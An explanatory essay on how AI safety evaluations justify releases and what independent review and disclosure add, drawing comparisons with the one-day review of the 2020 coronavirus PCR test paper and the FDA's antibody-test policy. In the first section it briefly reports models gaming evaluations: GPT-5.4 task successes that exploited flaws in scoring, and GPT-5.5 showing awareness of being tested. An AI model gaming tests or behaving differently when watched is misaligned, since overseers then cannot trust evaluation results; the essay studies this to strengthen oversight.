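# Independent Review and Disclosure of the Safety Evaluations Behind AI Deployment Decisions

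## How a safety evaluation comes to justify a release, and what review can add

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a test or study of what harm the system could do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations before each deployment decision, which is a decision about whether to release a model, publish its weights (the learned numbers, which let anyone run and alter the model), or use it internally. They report the results in a system card, a document released with the model, and cite those results as grounds for going ahead. Usually the same company chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and makes the decision.

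Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models or check developers' safety claims, now take part in many releases. In an independent review, people who did not produce an evaluation and do not gain from its result examine the evaluation and its conclusion. Readers of a system card often cannot tell whether the third-party work meets that definition. Conrad Stosz, chair of an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, described transparency as "quite poor overall right now" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026).

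One worry is that developers will be dishonest about their safety evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, notes that Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. But a sincere team working to a launch date can also make mistakes, at any of six points from choosing the evaluation's question to approving the release.

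### From a question to a release

A developer that wants to claim its model could not give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon first needs a question specific enough to test. "Is the model a biological risk?" is too vague. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state the type of actor, the route to misuse and the capability that would matter. In their example, the actor is a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about 15,000 dollars, trying to synthesise a dangerous pathogen. The same test may be worthless if the actor is a trained virologist. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends fixing the question before developing or running anything and recording what the question leaves out. Government AI institutes from ten members agreed on this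 guidance. An outsider needs that record, with its date, to know that nobody narrowed the question to suit the results.

Seemingly clerical choices about a test can decide its outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from the nonprofit SecureBio. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) write in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the tie probably came from the test's format. OpenAI had used a version with a single correct option per question. SecureBio's recommended version, which it published only after OpenAI's report, asks for every correct option and is much harder. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point gap that readers of OpenAI's system card could not see.

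The setup around the model matters as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the final score was only a lower bound on the model's ability. To judge a test, an outsider therefore has to see the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the tools and budget, the prompting method and at least one sample question.

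The third link is the result, which requires interpretation as well as measurement. When the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a stated reliability) of roughly 13 hours. After reviewers read the runs and found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the task or its scoring, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

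Even a perfectly scored result carries less information than it seems to. Say that testers try 50 times to provoke a harmful behaviour and never see it. If the true rate of the behaviour is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 clean trials is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

Zero failures in 50 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 5.8%. At that rate, a service that received ten thousand such requests a day would misbehave about 580 times a day. Lowering the bound below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures assume independent trials sampled at random, which is the favourable case. Fifty rewordings of one prompt are closer to a single trial than to fifty, and an attacker searches for failures rather than sampling at random. Sampling uncertainty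 also affects ordinary scores. In a worked example from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), 83 right answers out of 100 give a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87 is not necessarily better.

A reader also has to know how many tests there were. If a model is dangerous and five independent tests would each miss the danger 5% of the time, the chance that at least one misses it is $1-0.95^5$, about 23%. If the developer publishes only a test that found no danger, a reader who thinks it was the only test will put the chance of such an error at 5%.

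We can quantify the damage if we also assume that the tests never raise a false alarm. One clean test, run alone, should cut a reader's estimate of the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 20. Learning only that at least one of five tests came back clean should cut it by a factor of about 4.4. Five clean tests out of five would be close to conclusive if the tests' errors were independent, because a dangerous model would then produce that result about three times in ten million. But errors are not independent when tests share a prompting method or an early copy of the model. A team that drops a test in good faith because it "didn't work" has the same effect on the reader as a team that hides one.

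The developer has to infer something about the world from the result. Evaluators split this step into construct validity (does the test measure the ability it claims to measure?) and external validity (does the result hold outside test conditions?). A quiz on pathogens, for example, may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability it was meant to test. Scores also need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change how capable a model appears. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores with those of earlier Gemini models, and the model looked somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, and the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

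The inference is harder still when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, gave GPT-5.5 a scenario in which high scores might lead to a blocked release. The model kept answering correctly, but OpenAI reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of those samples that the model was aware of an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. To judge such a result, an outsider needs the baselines, the argument for the proxy and, where possible, the reasoning traces.

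A threshold determines what conclusion a score supports. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish scores that would "rule in" a dangerous capability from scores that would "rule out" one. In their example, novices score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test. A model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert skill, but a higher score only justifies further testing. It matters most that the developer sets the threshold before seeing the score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, described defining thresholds in advance as a longer-term goal. Reed and colleagues examined three prominent system cards from spring 2025 and found that none gave concrete conditions that would have overturned the developer's conclusions.

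The deployment decision comes last, and evaluation scores alone don't determine it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of leading AI developers, companies typically first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards, test those, and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the intended use. Whether the risk is acceptable is a judgement, so an outsider needs to know who made it, what they had read, how long they had and who objected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a rule from an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced. Under that rule, if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to deploy, they would send the decision, the capability report and any internal or external feedback to the board and to the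 company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward. Directors would therefore see any objections, but the public had no assurance of seeing them.

### Kinds of review

A referee is a person or body that reviews an evaluation and gives a reasoned judgement on it. Referees can be involved at several points in this chain. The table lists internal review alongside the five kinds of outside assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes as checks on a developer's claims.

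| Kind of review | What the reviewer does | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Colleagues outside the testing team check its work | Slips that only people who know the system would notice | Assumptions that the whole company shares |
| Methodology review | Examines whether the tests measure what they claim to | A hacking exercise that rewards puzzle-solving | Errors in the actual run |
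| Holistic review | Traces the argument from evidence to safety conclusion | Absence of evidence treated as evidence of absence | How safeguards perform under attack |
| Replication | Runs the developer's tests again | Scoring errors, results that hang on one prompt | A badly chosen question |
| Open-ended assessment | Tests the model by the reviewer's own methods | Risks the developer never looked for | Whatever the reviewer's own methods cannot elicit |
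| Adversarial testing | Attacks the safeguards as a malicious user might | Filters that stop direct requests and let indirect ones through | Attacks that nobody on the team thought of |

The Forum groups methodology review, holistic review and replication under "confirmation"; all three work within the developer's own framework. Holistic review often examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Replication is most useful when a result is surprising or just under a threshold, but it requires a near-identical copy of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders seldom get. Open-ended assessment and adversarial testing come under "robustness" because they test whether the conclusion holds under a different method.

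A third heading, "supplementation", deserves some suspicion. It covers outside specialists who design tests for the developer's internal use or provide extra staff in a busy period. A company that lacks biologists should hire some, but they are then helping to produce the evaluation, and no one has yet checked it. A system card may therefore mention work with external experts even though no independent review took place.

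The typology is a useful description of what companies do, but it is not a standard, since it comes from an association of the companies under review and recommends outside assessment "where appropriate". The Forum also considers a company's own staff capable of open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the testing team. Among more demanding schemes, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to non-public information. Even a thorough review has limits. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe, and evaluators who spoke to NPR in 2026 still doubted that test results predict real-world behaviour.

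### Results, evidence and referees' reports

Developers can disclose three things about a safety evaluation, and publishing one is often mistaken for publishing all three. The first is the results, meaning the scores and the conclusion. The second is evidence transparency, which means publishing enough of the underlying material for outsiders to form their own judgement: sample questions, prompting methods, numbers of runs and failed tests. The third is referee transparency, which means publishing who reviewed the evaluation, on what terms, what they wrote and how the developer responded.

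System cards are strongest on results. The three that Reed and colleagues examined, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of their time and predate the STREAM standard. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one card, and seven were not met even in part by any card. For instance, Anthropic's card for Opus 4 reported a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so a reader could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning.

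Some of this withholding is justified. A full set of weapons questions would help people who want to build weapons, anyone can reuse a published jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards), and test questions that reach the internet end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test unreliable. ISED proposes giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer. To keep the public informed, McCaslin and colleagues also propose that the developer show the sensitive material to an independent party and include that party's statement about it in the system card.

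Referees' reports matter most when the evidence has to stay secret, because the public then has nothing else to judge by. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Published reviews like these can still have passages redacted at the reviewed party's request or for security.

### Five questions for any review

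Medical testing, building materials and nuclear power all met versions of this problem before AI did. Five questions make the cases comparable.

1. Who chose the referee, and who paid? A referee who depends on the developer for the next engagement has a reason to be agreeable, and money is only one form of dependence. METR has disclosed that it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, yet that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them.

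2. Did the review come before the decision? A later review can improve the next evaluation. It cannot stop the release, and a developer that has published a model's weights usually has no way to take them back.

3. What did the referee see? Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a range that runs from putting questions to the model and reading its answers, with minimal background information, up to full access to its internal workings, the right to retrain it and comprehensive documentation. Thin access produces false negatives, since a reviewer who meets only refusals may be unable to tell a model that cannot help from one that will not. Time counts as access too. The AI Security Institute reckons that its deepest tests take several weeks; for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues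 note, it had less than one.

4. What reached the public? The answer may be the results, the evidence, the referee's own report, or a summary of that report in the developer's words.

5. What happened when the referee disagreed? The developer might delay the release, add a safeguard, print the objection beside its own reply, or do nothing. Without a record of how it treats dissent, a reader cannot tell whether a favourable review means that the referee found no fault or that the fault never got out.

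## The coronavirus PCR test paper that was refereed in a day

On 21 January 2020 a group of virologists sent the journal *Eurosurveillance* a paper on a laboratory test for the new coronavirus from Wuhan. The editors accepted it on 22 January and published it the next day. *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR* (Corman, Landt et al., 2020) described a test that the group had designed without a sample of the virus, and laboratories around the world adopted the test. The senior author was Christian Drosten of the Charité hospital in Berlin. In November 2020 a group of 22 critics asked the journal to retract the paper, partly because they thought nobody could review such work properly in 24 hours.

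The test mostly worked, though it had one real defect, but nobody outside the journal could see that somebody had checked it. In the argument that followed, people confused the question of whether the test worked with the question of whether outsiders could see that it had been checked.

### What the test does and what its makers could check

A PCR test looks for a short stretch of a virus's genes and copies it until there is enough to detect. The coronavirus stores its genes as RNA, so an enzyme first transcribes the RNA into DNA. Two primers, which are short synthetic strands of DNA, bind to the ends of the chosen stretch, and a second enzyme copies whatever lies between them. Each cycle of heating and cooling at best doubles the number of copies, so a sample that starts with $N_0$ copies has, after $n$ cycles,

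$$N = N_0 \cdot 2^n.$$

A fluorescent probe lights up as the copies accumulate, and the machine records the cycle threshold, which is the cycle at which the light crosses a set level. The light crosses that level later when there is less virus. A delay of two cycles means that the sample had about a quarter of the starting material, or that the test is about four times less sensitive.

A primer that fits badly wastes some of that material, so a sample with little virus may never cross the threshold, which produces a false negative. A false positive is a signal from a sample that contains no virus. This can happen, for instance, when virus RNA has contaminated the reagents or when the primers bind to each other.

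Corman and colleagues began designing their tests before the virus's genome was public. They downloaded 729 sequences of SARS-related viruses from a public database, removed duplicates and artificial sequences, and drafted candidate tests from the remaining 375. When the first genome of the new virus appeared online on 10 January, they picked the three candidates that matched it best. They recommended screening with the E gene test and confirming any positive result with the RdRp gene test.

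They measured sensitivity first on the SARS virus of 2003, and then on synthetic RNA with the exact sequence of the new virus. On the synthetic RNA, the E test needed 3.9 copies per reaction to give a positive result 95% of the time, and the RdRp test needed 3.6. No test could do much better, because if reactions contain $\lambda$ copies on average, a share $e^{-\lambda}$ of them contain none. The share with at least one copy, $1-e^{-\lambda}$, reaches 0.95 only when $\lambda$ is about three.

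To check for false positives, the team ran both tests on 297 stored samples from patients with other respiratory infections, supplied by five laboratories in Germany, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and the UK. Four reactions gave a weak signal that disappeared on repetition. The team attributed these signals to handling and counted no false positives. If we treat the samples as a random draw, the formula for clean trials in the previous section gives an upper bound of about 1% on the true false-positive rate.

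This was a respectable amount of checking for three weeks' work. It did not show how often the test would detect the virus in real swabs from infected people, using another laboratory's reagents, because, as Corman and colleagues acknowledged, the international public health community had no patient samples yet.

### In use before the referees saw it

The team gave the first version of its protocol to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 13 January, eight days before submitting the paper, when it had tested 75 clinical samples rather than 297. A second version, Corman, Bleicker and colleagues (2020), *Diagnostic detection of 2019-nCoV by real-time RT-PCR*, followed on 17 January. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) technical guidance* later listed that version in a table beside protocols from China, Hong Kong, Japan, Thailand and the United States. In *Letter to the editor*, Pillonel,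 Scherz and colleagues (2020), at the university hospital in Lausanne, noted that laboratories had treated these methods as reference protocols since mid-January, and that WHO had relayed them without validating them.

So the journal's referees could not hold the test back, but they could find mistakes early and tell laboratories how far to trust the validation.

*Eurosurveillance* explained the speed a year later, in its *Response to retraction request and allegations of misconduct and scientific flaws* (2021). The authors had enquired before submitting, and the editors had two independent experts on standby. Both started at once and, within hours, sent in assessments that were positive overall. The authors were also available to answer questions, and everyone worked outside normal hours. The editors noted that since 2015 they had published about 30% of their rapid communications within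 two weeks of submission, but at most two regular articles a year that quickly.

That is a fair account of how a one-day review can be real. The comparison with other papers helps the journal less than it may seem, because two weeks is much longer than one day. A better precedent is another paper in the same issue, on the epidemiology of the Wuhan outbreak, which the editors say was reviewed just as quickly.

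There was also an argument for speed. Corman and colleagues pointed out that regulatory evaluation of a diagnostic test can take months and typically ends after an outbreak has peaked. For most laboratories in January 2020, the alternative to a quickly checked test was no test, and any laboratory that adopted the protocol would normally verify it on its own equipment first. The editors relied on this laboratory verification when they defended the paper.

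### One wrong letter

The defect was in a primer of the confirmatory RdRp test. Primers sometimes contain a mixture of two bases at one position so that they match several related viruses. At the twelfth position of one RdRp primer, Corman and colleagues had specified "S", a mixture of C and G. Pillonel and colleagues compared the primer with 1,623 complete genomes of the new virus available on 7 May 2020 and found that neither base matched any of them. A mixture of A and G would have matched.

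The mismatch can be found without a laboratory because it is visible in the paper's own alignment of primers against virus sequences. The 17 January protocol has the same S, although its key to the mixture codes leaves that letter out. The key in the printed paper includes it, so somebody had attended to the letter in the meantime without correcting it. According to *Review of the Microbiological Diagnostic Approaches of COVID-19*, a team led by Vogels had found the mismatch in 990 of 992 genomes by late March.

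The laboratory in Lausanne had run the E and RdRp tests side by side on 893 samples. Both tests were positive in 115 cases, and in those the RdRp test crossed its threshold 2.4 cycles later on average, which would mean roughly a fivefold loss of sensitivity if the two tests were otherwise identical. In another 10 cases the E test was positive and the RdRp test negative, and the reverse never happened. A laboratory that followed the recommended order, E first and RdRp to confirm, would have failed to confirm those 10 patients, or 8% of the 125 who were positive on E.

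In *Authors' response*, Corman and Drosten (2020) accepted that the RdRp test crossed the detection threshold later but denied that the mismatch was the reason. They blamed the general design of the primers, especially the lower temperature at which one of them comes loose from its target. *Comparative Performance of SARS-CoV-2 Detection Assays Using Seven Different Primer-Probe Sets* (Nalla et al., 2020), which they cited, had found the RdRp set the least sensitive of those it compared. At about 63 copies of the virus genome per reaction, the RdRp set detected the virus in 17 of 20 runs, while the E set, two American sets and a commercial kit detected it in all 20.

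The fullest comparison, *Multicentre comparison of quantitative PCR-based assays to detect SARS-CoV-2, Germany, March 2020* (Muenchhoff, Mairhofer and colleagues, 2020), appeared in *Eurosurveillance* itself in June 2020, with Drosten among its authors. Seven German laboratories, using 11 test systems between them, tested blinded dilutions of one patient's sample. Most systems, including the E test, could detect about five copies of viral RNA per reaction. In a retest of 28 weakly positive patient samples, the original RdRp test missed 16, and a redesigned version detected 11 of those 16.

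The team picked those 28 hard cases because an American test had barely detected them, so 16 out of 28 is far higher than the miss rate in ordinary patients. Picking them this way also favours the American test in comparisons with the others. Still, Muenchhoff and colleagues concluded that the weakness may have affected the confirmation of some cases early in the pandemic, and that the protocol needed amending.

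The redesign had changed both the wrong letter and the temperature mismatch, so it didn't show which was at fault. Bustin, Kirvell and colleagues (2021), in *RT-qPCR Diagnostics*, came closer to an answer by replacing only the faulty primer with one that matched the virus exactly. Sensitivity rose about fourfold across five brands of reagents. They also found that the original primers worked over a wide range of temperatures, which counts against Corman and Drosten's explanation. The loss of sensitivity came mainly from the first step, in which an enzyme transcribes RNA into DNA, and it shrank when they ran that step separately with other primers.

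Bustin and colleagues judged it unlikely that the mismatch would produce many false positives, since a badly fitting primer makes a test miss the virus, and diagnostic laboratories routinely check for false signals. Some laboratories did report false positives. The critics' list of studies includes contaminated primers in one laboratory, and late false signals on the E test reported by Konrad, Eberle and colleagues (2020), *Rapid establishment of laboratory diagnostics for the novel coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 in Bavaria*. Konrad and colleagues stressed that the same primers and probes performed differently on different PCR systems. A further complaint, that tests pick up traces of virus in people who are no longer infectious, concerns what a positive result means for a patient and could not be fixed by choosing different primers.

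### The retraction request and the journal's answer

On 27 November 2020, Borger, Malhotra and colleagues sent the journal a critique titled *External peer review of the RTPCR test to detect SARS-CoV-2*. They alleged ten major flaws in the PCR test paper, including poor primer design, an inadequate protocol and no accurate validation. They also alleged undisclosed conflicts of interest, and took the 24 hours between the paper's submission and acceptance as a sign that the journal had either skipped systematic review or done it badly. Two of the PCR test paper's authors sat on the journal's editorial board.

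The most common reply to the critics was that they had done no experiments. In January 2021 the critics, who called themselves the International Consortium of Scientists in Life Sciences (ICSLS), answered with an *Addendum* listing 20 laboratory studies. By their count, 17 of these had found problems with the test's primers.

The journal rejected the request on 4 February 2021. It had excluded the two board members from the proceedings and consulted five laboratory experts, who found the paper scientifically adequate for its purpose, given the data and material available so early in the pandemic. The other associate editors had read the full file on the original review and confirmed that the reviewers were independent experts. The board said that membership was not a conflict of interest, because members take no part in handling their own papers and the journal had often rejected their work.

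Both sides made mistakes. The critics were right that the RdRp primer was faulty and should have been fixed, although other laboratories had reported the fault six months earlier. In January 2021, ICSLS complained that the primers WHO distributed still had the fault, seven months after a paper Drosten co-authored had called for an amendment. But the critics mainly warned of false positives, and the best-supported defect causes false negatives. A correction would have been a more obvious remedy than retraction for one faulty primer in a test whose screening half worked well.

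The record on conflicts of interest is mixed. Two authors, Olfert Landt and Marco Kaiser, worked for Tib-Molbiol, the company that made the primers and probes. The paper listed that affiliation from the start, but the formal conflict-of-interest statement was added only on 29 July 2020, according to the journal's *Addendum for Euro Surveill. 2020;25(3)* (2020). Five outsiders examined the science, but only the journal's own associate editors examined how the review was conducted, and two of their colleagues had co-written the paper. The editors may well have judged correctly, but a sceptic had no way to tell whether they had.

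### What an outsider could see

For a year, the only public record of the review was three dates under the paper's title. The *Response* then added that two independent experts had refereed the paper and that their verdicts were positive overall. The editors had chosen the referees, which is better than the authors choosing them. The journal did not disclose what the referees had examined, what they had objected to or what the authors had changed.

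If neither referee noticed the letter S, the critics have a point about haste. If one of them did, and the authors replied that a single mismatch would do no harm, then the review worked and the authors made a judgement that later turned out badly. Only the referees' reports could show which of these happened.

The editors said they withheld the reports because the journal uses double-blind review, in which neither authors nor referees learn each other's names, and treats referees' reports as internal documents. They wrote that sharing them would break the confidentiality that medical editors' associations expect of such journals. The blinding can hardly have hidden the authors' names here, because the 17 January protocol had Drosten's name on its first page and an expert in the field would have recognised the test. The promise to the referees matters more, because people who reviewed on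 the understanding that their words would stay private could fairly expect the journal to keep them private.

Critics asked for the original referees' report in 2020 and, by their account, were refused on the ground that disclosure would undermine the purpose of scientific investigations. A better-documented request came in April 2021 from Klaas van Dijk (2021), a Dutch citizen who regarded several of the critics as spreaders of false information. He asked the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU agency that publishes the journal and is subject to EU law on access to documents, for anonymised copies of the five later experts' reports. He expected the reports to refute the critics.

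The ECDC refused. Van Dijk's appeal of 21 May quotes its reasons: it saw no overriding public interest, the reports contained names and personal opinions, and only a limited number of people had the expertise to be asked for such a report. He replied that the agency could delete the names, and that one of the five, Stephen Bustin, had already identified himself on Twitter. (If so, the Bustin who published the experiments on the primer in August 2021 had earlier advised the journal on the dispute.)

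Secrecy did not help the journal with the public either. According to a reader's comment under Retraction Watch's report *On COVID-19 PCR testing paper* (2021), Borger complained that he had received comments from one expert when he expected five. Van Dijk thought the journal had a scientific answer to the critics, but he could not show it to anyone, and he warned that they would keep telling their followers that the journal had none.

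### What happens when journals open their referees' reports

The ECDC's most serious point is that the pool of experts is small. If publishing reviews drives referees away or makes them timid, readers will be able to see the reviews, but the reviews will be worse. Medical journals have tested whether this happens, and the best evidence comes from randomised trials at the *BMJ*.

Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and randomly chose one of the two to be named to the paper's authors. Two editors and the corresponding author then scored the reviews on a five-point scale. Anonymous reviews averaged 3.06 and signed ones 3.09, a difference well within chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their recommendations or the time they took. Recruiting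 reviewers who would be named was harder, since 35% of them declined, against 23% of those offered anonymity. At those rates, an editor who needs two referees has to approach 3.1 people on average instead of 2.6.

The second trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), randomised papers so that some reviewers learned, after agreeing to review, that their signed report might appear on the journal's website. The others wrote only for the authors and editors, as usual. Across 471 papers, the editors' scores for review quality differed by 0.04 points between the groups (95% interval −0.09 to 0.17). Reviewers told about possible posting spent 25 minutes longer on their reviews. Of the 1,039 people approached, 568 (55%) refused to take part, and the investigators linked the refusals to the prospect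 of posting.

In those trials, reviews carried the referee's name. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined a pilot in which Elsevier published the reports but let referees stay anonymous. It covered 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017, before and during the pilot. Publication did not significantly change referees' willingness to review, their recommendations or their speed. Only 8.1% of referees agreed to have their names published. The pilot was not a randomised trial, so other changes over those years could have hidden an effect. Taken with the *BMJ* results, though, it suggests that referees object more to being named than to having their reports published.

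*Nature* adopted that arrangement in June 2025. It had offered authors the option since 2020, and now publishes the referees' reports and the authors' replies with every newly submitted research paper it accepts. Referees remain anonymous unless they choose otherwise. So far, the policy is evidence only that a leading journal considers the drawbacks acceptable.

None of this shows that reviewers catch more mistakes when their reports are open. Testing that requires planting mistakes in a paper and counting how many the reviewers find. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) did this in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 *BMJ* reviewers. The 221 who returned a review found about two each, and signing made no difference.

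That number is also relevant to the one-day review. If two independent referees each have a one in four chance of catching a given flaw, the chance that at least one catches it is $1-0.75^2$, or about 44%. A slower review by the same two people might easily have missed the letter S as well. Ten independent readers would catch it 94% of the time, and publishing the primer sequences in effect recruited those readers.

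### What carries over to safety evaluations

These studies give little support to an evaluator or developer who keeps a review of an AI system private on the ground that publication would spoil it. In journals, the measured drawbacks were some extra refusals and 25 more minutes per review. Anyone who expects greater drawbacks in AI should explain why. There may be good reasons. Few people can assess a biological-weapons evaluation, for example, so a 12-point rise in refusals would hurt more there than at a general medical journal.

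But a journal referee is usually an unpaid volunteer who answers to an editor, while an AI safety evaluator often answers to the developer. The editor decides what to publish, and no trial at the *BMJ* tested whether referees write differently when the author can decline to invite them back. Anonymity in a journal protects a junior scientist from a powerful author. With only a handful of AI evaluators, it would mainly hide which of them depends on which company, so the case for naming organisations is stronger than the case for naming individual academics. METR already publishes its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports under its own name.

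The trials also measured how good a review looked to editors and authors, whereas a safety review is worth having if it stops or changes bad decisions. Nobody has randomised AI releases to open and closed review. Copying the journal model directly would be risky too, because *Nature* publishes referee reports only for papers it accepts. A developer that followed the same rule would publish the reviews of models it had released, and the public would never see a review that led it to delay or cancel one. The studies don't cover redaction either, because referees of medical papers seldom handle material that would help someone build a weapon.

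Outside laboratories could check the PCR test themselves, a protection that most AI evaluations lack. The test's primer sequences were public and hospital laboratories soon had their own patient samples, so by May a group in Lausanne had reported in print an error that two referees may have missed in January. Governments could later retest commercial antibody tests because they could buy the tests and collect blood samples. Outsiders can seldom rerun a developer's safety evaluation in this way, so if the developer's referees miss an error, there may be no outside group able to find it.

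## Antibody tests sold on their makers' own validation

On 16 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began letting companies sell coronavirus antibody tests that it had not reviewed. An antibody test detects proteins in the blood that the immune system makes in response to an infection, so it can show that someone has had the virus. The PCR test in the previous section shows whether someone is carrying it now. Companies had to validate their own tests, notify the FDA, and state in their test reports that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the results could not diagnose an infection or rule one out.

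By the end of March, 37 companies had notified the FDA, according to BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*. The number had risen to 164 by the end of April. The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May. By then a government laboratory had started testing the kits on its own blood samples, and some of the kits barely worked.

### Why the FDA chose speed

The agency already had a fast route for new tests, the emergency use authorisation, which requires only a reasonable belief that a product may be effective. *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts a company's emergency request at 100 to 200 pages, against about 2,000 for full approval. Under the March policy, companies did not have to submit even an emergency request for antibody tests.

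The FDA had just seen the risk of depending on one authorised test. On 4 February it authorised a PCR test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a day after receiving the complete request. Within a week, public laboratories reported that a component didn't work, and an FDA official later traced the fault to contamination during manufacturing. The FDA authorised no other test until 29 February. These details come from *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's internal watchdog. The report also describes a shortage of reviewers. FDA microbiology staff normally handle about 100 test applications a year, but that spring they received more than 100 emergency requests a month. The agency decided to spend their time on tests for current infection.

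Errors in antibody tests also seemed less dangerous. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, senior FDA officials Shah and Shuren (2020) explained that the tests were not meant to diagnose patients. Researchers would use them to find out how far the virus had spread and whether antibodies gave immunity. The policy also restricted the tests to laboratories with certified technical expertise, and several of those laboratories checked commercial kits themselves before choosing one.

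Political leaders were promoting antibody tests as a way to open up the economy before any such tests existed, according to *Antibody (serology) tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021). Individuals hoped that a positive result would free them from restrictions. The FDA's safeguard governed which laboratories ran the tests but did little about sellers' claims or how people used their results. Some companies falsely advertised FDA approval, and others sold their kits for diagnosis or for use at home.

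### The reversal

From 4 May, a company had to send the FDA an authorisation request, with its validation data, within 10 business days of notifying the agency. Companies already selling tests had 10 business days from the date of the new policy. Companies could still sell their tests before the FDA reviewed them. Laboratories that developed their own antibody tests remained exempt, as O'Reilly explained to doctors in *What you should know on FDA's new SARS-CoV-2 antibody test rules*.

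On that date 12 antibody tests had authorisation, most of them granted only a few days earlier, and more than 200 were under review. By November 2020 the FDA had removed 167 tests from its list of those allowed on the market. By February 2021 it had removed 225 listings, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on import alert, which lets officials stop their products at the border. The FDA also removed tests whose makers never applied for authorisation, so these figures don't show how many tests were inaccurate.

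Jeffrey Shuren, who co-wrote the May statement, and his colleague Timothy Stenzel assessed the policy in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that month. They called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they knew by then, they would not have let antibody tests be sold without review, according to excerpts reprinted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). MedTech Dive reported that they also blamed government officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy.

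### Samples the makers did not hold

The independent evaluation took place at the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research, which the National Cancer Institute sponsors. The cancer laboratory was a reasonable choice because, according to the institute, it already had an advanced antibody-testing unit and expertise in human papillomavirus vaccines. The CDC ran some of the evaluations. The Cancer Letter's *FDA publicly shares antibody test performance data from kits* names the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the Mount Sinai Health System among the suppliers of reference samples.

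The evaluators tested each kit on 110 frozen samples, which FDA describes alongside the results. Thirty came from people with a confirmed infection and contained antibodies. The other 80 dated from before 2020, when the virus was not known to be circulating in the United States. Ten of those 80 came from people with HIV and were used to check whether other antibodies would cause a positive result. For most laboratory kits that gave borderline readings, the evaluators counted those readings as errors. They recorded the production lot of nearly every kit.

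A company that validates its own test can choose easy samples or adjust the test until it gets those samples right. It can't do either if someone else holds the samples. A private set of questions gives an AI evaluator part of the same protection, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. But unlike an antibody kit, a model that runs on the developer's servers exposes every question to the developer. To keep the questions private, the evaluator needs either the developer's agreement not to keep them or a way to run the model on its own machines.

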